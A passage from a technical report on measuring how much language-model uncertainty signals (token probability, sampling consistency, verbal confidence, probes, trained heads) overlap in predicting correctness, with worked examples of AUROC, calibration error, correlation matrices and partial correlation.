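# Separating what a language model's uncertainty signals share from what each adds

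## The five kinds of uncertainty signal and the question of what each adds

Uncertainty quantification for language models tries to give each answer a number that tracks the chance that the answer is right. This is useful because a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. If the number is good, a program can use it to decide when to withhold an answer, pass it to a person or look the matter up. Researchers have proposed many such numbers. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, sort them into four families: token probabilities, the model's own statements, similarity among several responses, and readings of the model's internals. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, instead group them by the access to the model that each requires, and note that almost all of this work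 assumes a single question with a single answer.

In this report, a signal is any such number, and the outcome is what it has to predict. The outcome is usually whether the answer is correct, but it can also be something else, such as whether the model later withholds the answer.

In an invented example, a user asks a model what year the Øresund Bridge between Denmark and Sweden opened, and the model answers 1999. The product of the answer's token probabilities is 0.62. Of ten new answers sampled for the same question, six are 1999, three are 2000 and one is 2001. When asked for its confidence, the model outputs 95%. A probe, a small classifier fitted to the model's hidden states, gives 0.30. A trained head, an extra output module trained on past errors, gives 0.45.

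The five numbers average 0.58, but averaging treats them as five separate pieces of evidence, and they may not be. The first two agree closely because sampling draws answers according to the token probabilities. For an answer this short, the share of samples giving 1999 is roughly an estimate of the probability of 1999, so including both numbers counts the same evidence twice. The 95% looks like separate evidence, but if this model outputs 95% for nearly everything, the number adds very little information. The probe comes closest to the truth here, since the bridge opened in July 2000 (builders had joined the last section in August 1999), but one question can't show that the probe is reliable on others. The user needs to know how each signal behaves over many answers and how much of its information the other signals already contain.

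### Computing the signals

**Token-probability confidence.** A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and gives each token a probability in light of everything before it. The probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q* is the product over its *T* tokens:

$$p(a \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

If the bridge answer consists of "19" with probability 0.65 and "99" with probability 0.95, the product is 0.62. Products shrink as answers grow. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each come to 0.36, though no single token was in much doubt. The usual repair is to take the geometric mean, which puts answers of different lengths on one footing:

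$$\bar p(a \mid q) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})\Big)$$

For the bridge this gives 0.79. Its inverse is called perplexity. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, credit perplexity to Frederick Jelinek and trace it through machine translation in the 2000s to its present use. Both measures depend on wording as well as content. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the last but the claim is false.

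**Sampling consistency.** Here one puts the same question to the model *K* times, with enough randomness in the decoding for the answers to differ, and takes the share that matches the answer under test:

$$C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\{a_i = a\}$$

When the answer being tested is also the most common one, this signal equals the majority share, which is 0.6 in the bridge example. Five or ten samples are typical, so the signal is coarse. With five samples, it can take only six values.

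Exact matching breaks down on free text, where "1999" and "It opened in 1999" are one answer in two wordings. Semantic entropy deals with this by counting meanings. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) recounts, Kuhn and colleagues devised the measure and Farquhar and colleagues later published a journal version. One samples several responses, then uses a second model that judges entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) to group them. Two responses share a meaning if each entails the other; a response that matches no existing group starts a new one. With $p_k$ as the weight of group *k*, the entropy is

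$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

It is zero when all samples agree, and 0.90 when ten samples fall into groups of six, three and one. The weights can be plain counts, as in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), or they can come from the samples' sequence probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, as in *Semantic Energy* (2025). The choice matters when separating signals, because the second form includes token probability.

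Entropy also describes the question as a whole, so it is the same whichever answer the model gives. If the model had answered 2000, the entropy would still be 0.90, but the share agreeing with the answer would drop to 0.3. Wang and Zhang distinguish the two as uncertainty about an input and confidence in an answer.

**Verbal confidence** is the confidence a model states when asked. The plainest prompt that Xiong and colleagues tried requests an answer and a confidence in it, with a note that confidence means how likely the answer is to be true. Other prompts request several guesses with a probability for each, or ask the model about its finished answer in a new session. If the model states its confidence in words ("fairly sure"), the phrases must then be converted to numbers. Xiong and colleagues credit the idea of verbal confidence to a 2022 paper by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain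 Evans, who fine-tuned a model to express it. Xiong and colleagues also found that the numbers cluster between 80% and 100%, mostly in multiples of five, which leaves large groups of answers tied. It is still unclear what the number reflects. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) considers two possibilities, a readout of the token probabilities or a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. If it were only a readout, verbal confidence would add nothing to token probability except noise.

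P(True) has features of both verbal confidence and token-probability confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and read off the probability of "(A)". The request resembles the one for verbal confidence, but the number comes from token probabilities and requires access to them. For that reason, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 error detectors, groups P(True) with the probability-based methods. However, P(True) uses the probability of a verdict on the answer, whereas token-probability confidence uses the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. P(True) is best treated as a separate self-evaluation signal, not as a substitute for either. One variant also draws on sampling consistency, because it shows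 the model five of its own samples before asking.

**Probes.** As a model processes text, each layer produces a hidden state, a long vector of numbers. A linear probe takes that vector *h* from one layer and computes

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights *w* and *b* come from fitting the formula to answers already marked right or wrong, while the model itself stays frozen. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) uses a classifier of this linear kind to predict whether the model's likeliest next token is the correct answer. A probe need not learn from correctness. The probes in *Semantic Entropy Probes* learn to predict semantic entropy from a single generation, so they are really a cheap substitute for sampling, and one should expect them to overlap with it.

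**Trained heads.** A head is a larger addition, and training it sometimes changes the model too. Kadavath and colleagues trained a head to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know". They drew 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, the question entered the training set 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with "don't know". They then fine-tuned the whole model along with the head, which bases its score on the question alone, before any answer exists. Later heads are lighter. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) provides ready-made heads for open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Mistral and Gemma 2. *Gaokerena* (2026), which builds on a head of this type for a Persian medical model, explains that the head takes attention maps and token-probability statistics from the frozen model and predicts whether the facts support each claim. Because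 the inputs include token probabilities, the head's predictions overlap somewhat with token-probability confidence.

| Signal | Access it needs | Cost beyond the answer itself |
|---|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Sampling consistency | Text only; semantic entropy adds an entailment model and, in one form, token probabilities | *K* further generations |
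| Verbal confidence | Text only | A few tokens, or one more query |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short further query |
| Probe | Hidden states and marked answers | Fitting once, then almost none |
| Trained head | Model internals and marked answers | Training once, then little |

Li and colleagues timed the detectors in their benchmark and found that those using repeated sampling consistently took longer than those that reuse a single generation.

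### Ranking and calibration

A signal can be good in two ways. It can rank right answers above wrong ones, and its values can match how often the answers are right.

AUROC measures the first. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six right-wrong pairs (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

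Calibration is the second property. Among answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, ECE, which sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\rvert$$

With all five answers in one bin, mean confidence is 0.66 and accuracy is 0.60, so the calibration error is 0.06. Halving every score keeps the order the same, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but mean confidence falls to 0.33 and the calibration error rises to 0.27. Giving every answer a score of 0.6 instead reduces the calibration error to zero, but the AUROC falls to 0.5 because every pair is now a tie.

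Real models can be well calibrated but mediocre at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, or badly calibrated but better at telling them apart. Wang and Zhang had models reason step by step and then give a confidence. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, GPT-5-mini had an ECE of 0.01 but a mediocre AUROC of 0.68. It got about 96% of the questions right, and a model that accurate can be well calibrated by always expressing high confidence. On the harder HotpotQA, the small model Qwen3-4B had a better AUROC, 0.73, but a very poor ECE of 0.64. It got 26% of the questions right, so its typical confidence was presumably around 90%. Its scores would be more useful than GPT-5-mini's for choosing which answers to check, but they would badly mislead a user who took the percentages at face value. Psychologists make the same distinction when they study self-assessment, and *Metacognition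 in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models under the names sensitivity and calibration. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), mixes the two.

A raw log-probability or entropy has to be mapped onto a scale from 0 to 1 before its calibration can be measured. AUROC depends only on how a signal ranks answers, so comparisons across kinds of signal mostly use it. Nan and colleagues compared three signals for Llama3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found AUROCs of 0.64 for verbal confidence, 0.69 for perplexity and 0.89 for sampling consistency. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, perplexity fell to 0.52, barely above chance. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier tests in which verbal confidence was near chance while linear probes reached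 0.6 to 0.8 on the same items.

More access to a model doesn't reliably improve the score. Li and colleagues report that text-only methods, probability-based methods and methods that use internal states all averaged 0.66 on Llama-3.2-3B. Individual internal-state methods ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

A ranking like this can help someone choose a single signal, but it doesn't show how much the signals overlap. Signals with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.69 might miss the same errors or quite different ones, and there is little reason to compute both if they miss the same ones.

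### Correlation and explained variance

The standard tools for overlap start from variance, the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. The correlation *r* between two quantities measures how far they move together in a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when they show no linear trend. Entropy rises with uncertainty while confidence falls, so a strong negative correlation between them means that the two signals agree.

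Explained variance, R², is about prediction. Suppose six of ten answers are right, and code right as 1 and wrong as 0. Someone with no signal does best by guessing 0.6 every time, and the mean squared error of that guess is 0.24, which is the variance of the outcome. Now bring in a signal that reads high for five answers, four of them right, and low for the other five, two of them right. The best guesses become 0.8 and 0.4, and the error drops to 0.20. The signal has removed a sixth of the original error:

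$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.20}{0.24} \approx 0.17$$

With one predictor and a straight-line fit, R² is the square of the correlation *r*, so an R² of 0.17 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41. The same signal has an AUROC of 0.71. Useful signals often have an R² this low when the outcome is either right or wrong, because such outcomes are hard to predict case by case.

R² is useful here because it extends to several signals at once. We fit the outcome using all the signals, then remove one and fit again. The drop in R² is that signal's unique variance. The variance that two or more signals could each have accounted for is their shared variance.

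### Two kinds of overlap

Measuring the correlation between two signals does not establish whether they overlap in what they predict about an outcome.

What a signal adds can change with the outcome being predicted, even when the signals and the correlation between them stay the same. In an example with eight answers, signal A is high for the first four and low for the last four. Signal B is the same except that it is low for the fourth answer and high for the fifth. The correlation between A and B is 0.5. If the first four answers are right and the rest wrong, A predicts correctness perfectly. B on its own has an R² of 0.25, but it adds nothing to A, so its unique variance is zero. The outcome could instead be whether the model keeps each answer when given a chance to withdraw it. If it keeps exactly those for which B is high, B predicts the outcome perfectly, while A has an R² of 0.25 on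 its own and a unique variance of zero.

In a linear analysis, two signals with zero correlation have no shared variance for any outcome. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the variation they share helps predict the outcome. For example, token probability and another score might both fall as answers get longer, and so correlate strongly in any dataset that mixes long and short answers. If length has no bearing on correctness in that dataset, the variation they share through length doesn't help predict correctness, and anything each signal contributes must come from the rest of its variation.

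A signal's unique contribution can only be defined relative to a particular outcome. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that three signals were partly correlated, but that what each added differed between the two outcomes tested. Verbal confidence followed the model's later decision to keep or withhold an answer more closely than it followed correctness. It might therefore have seemed redundant to someone who looked only at correctness, but the most informative of the three to someone who looked only at withholding.

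Even "correctness" covers several outcomes. The P(IK) head predicts how often the model gets a question right across many samples. A claim-level head predicts whether one statement inside a longer response has support, and sequence probability applies to one particular string of tokens. A signal that scores questions starts with an advantage if the outcome is the share of right answers per question, but it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score, so it can't predict which of them is right. Results also depend on how responses are marked. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the responses and left abstentions out of the scoring, so their results apply only to responses in which a model gave an answer.

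## Recording the signals for the same answers and measuring their overlap

Measuring overlap starts with a table that has one row per answer and one column per signal. The five invented rows below extend the Øresund example to other bridges. The model had to give the year each bridge opened.

| Bridge | Answer | Right? | Token probability | Share of 10 samples | Stated confidence | Probe | Trained head |
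|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate | 1937 | yes | 0.98 | 1.0 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Brooklyn | 1883 | yes | 0.90 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Tower Bridge | 1894 | yes | 0.84 | 0.9 | 95 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Øresund | 1999 | no | 0.62 | 0.6 | 95 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Humber | 1978 | no | 0.10 | 0.2 | no number | 0.22 | 0.31 |

Every entry in a row has to describe the same answer. Kim and Kang (2026) call this the alignment rule in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. It is easy to break, for example by computing the token probability of the benchmark's reference answer instead of the model's own. In their tests, that swap lowered the token score by 0.46 on average when they measured it with the prompt that had produced the model's answer.

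Sampling creates a similar problem. The token probability often comes from the greedy answer, which the model produces by always choosing the likeliest next token, while the agreement figure describes the most common answer among the samples. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) measure both signals on the same answer by taking token confidence from a sample in the majority group. This works if the correctness label and the stated confidence also describe the majority answer.

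Sometimes the labelled answers already exist. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) needed token probabilities for responses that human annotators had already checked. New responses would not have matched the annotations, so the researchers fed each old response back through the model that generated it and recorded the probability of every token given the ones before it, a procedure called teacher forcing.

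It helps to save not only the scores but also the full text, the log-probability of each token, every sample and the complete reply to the confidence question, so that you can find and correct scoring errors. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited 15 open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, focusing on five, with five wordings of each prompt. One wording asked for reasoning before the answer, but the scoring program took the first character of the reply as the answer. Average accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, appeared to fall from 0.80 to 0.14. Searching the same replies for their final answers raised it to 0.76. Without the saved text, the "Right?" column would have been mostly wrong, as would any analysis based on it.

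### Reading the token probabilities

The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang tested how much this matters using five open models and four question-answering datasets, 20 combinations in all. Their prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept the answers, stated confidences and correctness labels fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its token probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

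| Average over 20 combinations | After the bare question | In the prompt that produced the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token score | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| AUROC of the token score | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| AUROC of verbal confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |

For identical answers, verbal confidence looks clearly better in one column and somewhat worse in the other. The AUROC gap between the two signals moved by 0.189 on average, more than its average size of 0.145 after the bare question. The gap in calibration error moved by 0.287, compared with an initial size of 0.304. On each measure, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where the 95% intervals excluded a tie both before and after. Rescaling a signal can't change its AUROC, so the prompt must have changed how the answers were ranked. A signal that ranks the answers differently will usually correlate differently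 with the other signals too.

Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. When Kim and Kang replaced the plain question with that instruction, verbal confidence went from an average AUROC lead of 0.153 to a deficit of 0.019, though neither prompt mentioned confidence. Reporting only that the token probabilities come from a prompt "without a confidence request" is therefore not enough. Kim and Kang recommend publishing the full prompt and, if the model is scoring its own output, reading the score in the prompt that produced the answer. In an overlap analysis, the repeated samples should also come from that prompt.

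For multiple-choice questions, researchers must also choose whether to rescale the probabilities of the valid letters to sum to one. If the model gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.30, the other valid letters 0.10 together, and words such as "The" the remaining 0.60, the raw score is 0.30 and the rescaled score is 0.75. Papers report calibration error under the same name whichever score they use. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed it both ways for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and the two versions differed by 0.149 on average and by 0.825 in the worst case.

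For models that reason at length, the probability of the last token, or of the short final answer, is a poor summary. By the time the model writes its answer, the reasoning *r* has usually settled what the answer will be. The final token's probability is p(*a* | *q*, *r*), which takes that reasoning as given. The uncertainty we care about also includes the other ways the reasoning could have gone:

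$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_r p(r \mid q)\,p(a \mid q, r)$$

Suppose six of ten reasoning runs conclude that the Øresund Bridge opened in 1999 and four conclude that it opened in 2000, and each run then writes its conclusion with probability 0.99. The last-token score is 0.99 for every answer, right or wrong, although the model reaches 1999 only about 60% of the time. Repeating the whole run and counting the final answers estimates that 60%. Averaging the score over all the reasoning tokens avoids relying on the final 0.99, but it mixes in uncertainty about wording.

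Final-answer probabilities can cluster even without long reasoning. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a mean answer probability of about 0.88 for instruction-tuned models, against 0.57 to 0.60 for base models, which lack that tuning. In the larger instruction-tuned models, the values were often close to 1.

### Drawing samples and asking for confidence

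Semantic entropy is about as coarse as the sample share. With five samples, it ranges from 0 when all agree to 2.32 bits when all differ (*Do small language models know what they don't know?*, 2026). It can take only seven values, because five samples can be grouped into only seven combinations of group sizes.

The maximum also rises with the number of samples *K*. Pishehvar and colleagues divide the entropy by log *K* so that it always lies between 0 and 1. This gives every *K* the same maximum, but scores from different *K* still aren't interchangeable. If samples split evenly between two answers, the entropy is one bit whatever *K* is, so the divided score is 0.5 with four samples and 0.25 with sixteen. It is safer to use the same *K* in every row. Refusals and cut-off replies can still reduce the number of usable samples, so the table needs a column for that number. It should also be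 clear whether the scored answer is one of the samples, because if it is, its share can't fall below 1/*K*.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared 4, 8 and 16 samples across six models. Going from 4 to 16 cut the agreement score's root-mean-square calibration error from 0.436 to 0.339. Noise from small samples also lowers a signal's correlation with everything else, and correcting for this requires an estimate of the signal's reliability.

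Verbal confidence is sensitive to the prompt's wording. Zhang and colleagues tested three models with short remarks placed before the task. Praise raised the mean reported confidence from 8.4 to 8.8 on a scale of 0 to 10, and reduced its correlation with the answer's probability from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism and irrelevant sentences had smaller effects in the same directions. Asking the model to match its confidence to its internal probabilities made no significant difference. Asking for confidence can also change the other recorded signals. In base models, it slightly lowered the answer probabilities but left accuracy unchanged.

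If the model is asked for its confidence in a separate step, the table should record the exact answer string used in that question. Kim and Kang gave models two accepted forms of the same correct answer, and the form closer to the models' usual wording received 0.11 more confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Reports that contain no usable number

The Humber row has no stated confidence, and real tables can have many such gaps. Karmakar and Chatterjee recorded the share of replies from which their program could extract a number, separately for each model, dataset and prompt wording. For Mistral-7B with a paraphrased prompt, that share was 0.002 on SST-2, a sentiment test, which is one usable reply in 500 examples. It was 0.006 on a news-classification set and 0.046 on a test of entailment. With three other wordings, the same model passed their threshold of 0.80 in 12 of 15 cases. An average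 over all of them would have been 0.6 to 0.7, and a reader could have mistaken near-total failure in a few cases for a moderate problem in all of them.

The verbal confidence reports that could be parsed were far too high on hard questions. On MMLU-Pro, a ten-option knowledge test, the five main models got 16% to 29% right, and their mean verbal confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token-probability confidence for the same answers. On the four easier benchmarks, neither signal was consistently better calibrated. Parsing and calibration can fail separately, so a study of verbal confidence needs to report both.

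Dropping rows with missing values is safe only if the values are missing at random, and often they aren't. In Kim and Kang's data, the lowest parse rate (0.898) occurred where long answers reached the 32-token limit before the model stated its probability, so dropping those rows disproportionately removes long answers. A sensible check is to compare the accuracy and length of the dropped rows with those of the rest. All the correlations should use the same remaining rows, since otherwise two entries in the matrix may differ only because they describe different answers.

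Parsing can also introduce false variation. When Kim and Kang's program found no labelled probability, it used the first number between 0 and 1. This happened in 331 of 19,604 rows, and they got nearly the same result when they repeated the analysis without them. Mixed scales are harder to correct. Matta and colleagues note that some models mix fractions with percentages, so a bare "1" could mean either 1% or complete certainty.

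### When nearly every report is 100

A column can have no missing values and still contain almost no information. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and found that about 92% of their confidence reports were at the top of the scale. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) found that Gemma 3 1B reported a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of items, with an AUROC of 0.498.

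Ties on this scale severely limit how well the signal can separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a set of 1,000 answers might have 600 right, 400 wrong, and 950 reports of 100. Even if all 50 lower reports fall on wrong answers, the AUROC is only 0.56, because the other 350 wrong answers tie with every right one. The correlation with correctness is at most 0.28. Both figures depend entirely on 50 rows, so a few parsing errors among them could change the result.

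Saturation can also make a signal look better than it is. Matta and colleagues tested whether confidence obeys the rules of probability, using a reasoning model from the Qwen family. Under those rules, a model's confidence in answering a two-step question correctly can't exceed its confidence in answering the second step once it has the answer to the first. Verbal confidence broke this rule on 4.9% of questions and sampling consistency on 31.0%. But nearly all the verbal confidence values were close to 1, and a signal that is always 1 can't break the rule. On factual questions, verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.559, against 0.825 for sampling consistency. The probability of "True" in a self-check was also mostly near 1, and its AUROC was 0.596.

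A saturated signal can have a low correlation with every other signal, which is easy to mistake for independent information. Before computing any correlations, one should therefore check how many distinct values each column has and what share of rows has the most common value. Verbal confidence does work for some models, and *Screen Before You Interpret* reports AUROCs of 0.765 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.745 for Qwen 80B Thinking.

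### Building the correlation matrix

With the table complete, we turn all the signals the same way round, so that a high value always means confidence (entropy needs a minus sign), and correlate every pair of columns. For the token probability, sample share and probe in the bridge table, Pearson's *r*, the straight-line correlation defined earlier, gives this matrix:

| | Token probability | Sample share | Probe |
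|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 1 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Sample share | 0.98 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Right? | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The matrix is symmetric, so only one half needs reading. Token probability and sample share nearly duplicate each other, and the probe correlates slightly less with both. The bottom row shows how each signal correlates with the outcome, and the probe's correlation is the highest. Five rows of data are far too few for these patterns to mean much. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 items from larger sets, about 95% of their estimates (correlations and several other measures) came within 0.10 of the full-set value. So with 200 rows, a difference between correlations of 0.30 and 0.35 is probably not worth interpreting.

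Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to ranks instead of raw values. Kendall's τ counts pairs of answers. A pair is concordant if both signals put the same answer higher, and discordant if they disagree:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Token probability and sample share put nine of the ten pairs of bridges in the same order and reverse only one, Brooklyn and Tower Bridge. That gives τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80, while ρ is 0.90 and *r* is 0.98. The three coefficients have different scales, so a τ of 0.80 doesn't indicate weaker agreement than an *r* of 0.98. If we replace the token probabilities with their logarithms, *r* falls to 0.95 but the other two stay the same, because the order hasn't changed.

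Pearson correlation is the natural choice when the next step is a linear regression, because that regression's explained variance comes from the same linear relationships. It requires choosing a scale, such as probabilities or their logarithms. Spearman suits signals that have arbitrary units or that rise together but not in a straight line. Kendall is useful for short lists and is easy to interpret because it compares how many pairs of answers the two signals rank in the same order with how many they rank in opposite orders. Spearman and Kendall both need a version that handles ties, because sample shares and stated confidences often repeat.

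Kendall's τ is also good for comparing rankings of methods. Agnimo and colleagues ranked 46 uncertainty estimators by AUROC on four datasets and three models. The average τ between rankings was only 0.09 to 0.13 across datasets with the same model, compared with 0.30 to 0.71 across models on the same dataset. The best estimator on one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to the best on another.

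### Signals built on the same evidence

Published correlation matrices mostly show clusters of methods that share components. In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models grade student answers to 14 questions, with five gradings of each answer. They compared 14 uncertainty methods by computing the Pearson correlation between each pair and averaging it over questions, models and prompting strategies. Four of the methods use only the grades: the number of different grades, the majority share, the entropy and the lead of the most common grade over the next. These four correlated strongly with one another. The other ten compare the written reasons for the grades, and those that measured similarity in the same way (by shared words, numerical representations of meaning or entailment) formed tight clusters. The average correlations were generally above 0.5.

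Some of this agreement is inevitable, because the split among the five grades, such as three to two, determines all four grade-based scores. All 14 methods also use the same five gradings, so one odd grading can change many of the scores at once. The matrix is a good reason not to compute four versions of the same count, but we can't use it to learn how sampling consistency relates to token probability or verbal confidence, because every method in it uses repeated samples.

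Agnimo and colleagues covered more kinds of signal, computing Spearman correlations among their seven best estimators and averaging them over 12 pairs of model and dataset. Three estimators correlated with one another at 0.78 or more: the probability of the whole response, a version that uses an entailment model to judge whether alternative tokens would change the meaning, and a version that adjusts the probability by how much repeated samples differ. The third is classed as a sampling method, but token probability is one of its components. A score based on the model's attention weights correlated at 0.61 with the number of tokens, possibly because it adds up a contribution from each token. A measure of contradiction among samples correlated only weakly with the rest. A signal's components are therefore a better guide to its likely overlap with other signals than the category it is placed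 in.

### Verbal confidence across 30 models

Verbal confidence and token probability seem to share much less. Zhang and colleagues compared them in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and token probability was the probability of the chosen option, rescaled over the valid options. Across individual items, the average Pearson correlation was 0.135, so a straight-line fit from one signal accounts for less than 2% of the variance in the other.

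When Zhang and colleagues averaged each signal within each combination of task, model and prompt, the means correlated at 0.48, much higher than the item-level figure from the same data. Much of that correlation arose because instruction-tuned models tend to score higher than base models on both signals. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between means was about zero. Anyone deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs the item-level figure, so it's best to compute a matrix separately for each model and dataset and average the results, instead of pooling all the rows.

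On two tasks with free-text answers, verbal confidence was compared with semantic entropy from five samples, with the entropy's sign reversed. Across ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on the factual questions of TriviaQA, but only from −0.02 to 0.25 on the conversational questions of CoQA. Verbal confidence was averaged over the five samples, so each data point describes a question rather than a single answer. This version of semantic entropy also weights the groups of answers by sequence probability, so a high correlation could come from either the grouping or the probabilities.

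Saturation probably explains part of the low average correlation of 0.135, so the figure doesn't prove that verbal confidence contains different information. Zhang and colleagues found higher correlations where the reports were more spread out, even after controlling for model and task. For example, the spread of reports in the 14-billion-parameter base models fell from 1.23 points in Qwen2.5 to 0.71 in Qwen3, and the average correlation fell from 0.34 for the Qwen2.5 generation to 0.22 for the Qwen3 generation. The rest of the apparent separation could be noise or a real difference in what the two signals track, and the correlation between them isn't enough to determine which.

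## Splitting explained variance into unique and shared parts

To find out whether the part of verbal confidence that token probability doesn't explain is related to correctness, we also need each signal's correlation with correctness. In an invented example, verbal confidence (*v*) correlates at 0.30 with correctness (*y*), token probability (*t*) correlates at 0.45 with correctness, and the two signals correlate at 0.50 with each other. To keep the arithmetic simple, we standardize all three variables to mean 0 and variance 1, which doesn't change the correlations.

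### Removing one signal from another

Residualisation starts with a straight line that predicts verbal confidence from token probability. On the standard scale the slope of that line is simply the correlation, 0.50. The residual is what remains of verbal confidence after we subtract the prediction:

$$v' = v - 0.50\,t$$

For example, if an answer's token probability is one standard deviation above average, the line predicts a verbal confidence half a standard deviation above average. If the verbal confidence is only 0.2 standard deviations above average, the residual is −0.3, meaning that verbal confidence is lower than token probability predicts. Across all the answers, the residual has zero correlation with token probability. Its variance is 1 − 0.50² = 0.75, because subtracting the predictions removes a quarter of the variance in verbal confidence.

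The correlation between this residual and correctness is the semipartial correlation:

$$r_{y(v\cdot t)} = \frac{r_{yv} - r_{yt}\,r_{vt}}{\sqrt{1-r_{vt}^2}} = \frac{0.30 - 0.45\times 0.50}{0.866} \approx 0.087$$

The product in the numerator, 0.225, is the correlation that verbal confidence would have with correctness if token probability fully accounted for their relationship. The actual correlation is 0.30, which is 0.075 higher. Dividing this difference by 0.866, the standard deviation of the residual, converts it to a correlation.

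For a partial correlation, we residualise the outcome too. We predict correctness from token probability, keep the errors, and correlate them with the residual of verbal confidence. As *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook on regression, sets out, the three pairwise correlations are enough to compute it:

$$r_{yv\cdot t} = \frac{r_{yv} - r_{yt}\,r_{vt}}{\sqrt{1-r_{yt}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{vt}^2}} = \frac{0.075}{0.893\times 0.866} \approx 0.097$$

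Swapping the roles of the signals gives token probability a semipartial correlation of 0.35 and a partial correlation of 0.36.

The choice of which version to report makes little difference in this example, but it matters a lot when the other signals already explain most of the outcome. If they explain 90% of the variance and a new signal explains another 5%, the new signal's semipartial correlation is 0.22 but its partial correlation is 0.71, because it explains half of the remaining 10%. Reporting only partial correlations can therefore make a small addition look large.

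### Getting the same result from a regression

Most researchers don't residualise by hand. They put both signals into one regression and read off the weights. For standardised variables, the weight of verbal confidence is

$$\beta_v = \frac{r_{yv} - r_{yt}\,r_{vt}}{1-r_{vt}^2} = \frac{0.075}{0.75} = 0.10$$

and the same formula with the signals swapped gives 0.40 for token probability, so the fitted prediction is

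$$\hat y = 0.10\,v + 0.40\,t$$

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem states that the weight of 0.10 is exactly the slope we would get by regressing correctness on the residual *v′* alone. We can check this by replacing *v* with *v′* + 0.50*t*:

$$\hat y = 0.10\,(v' + 0.50\,t) + 0.40\,t = 0.10\,v' + 0.45\,t$$

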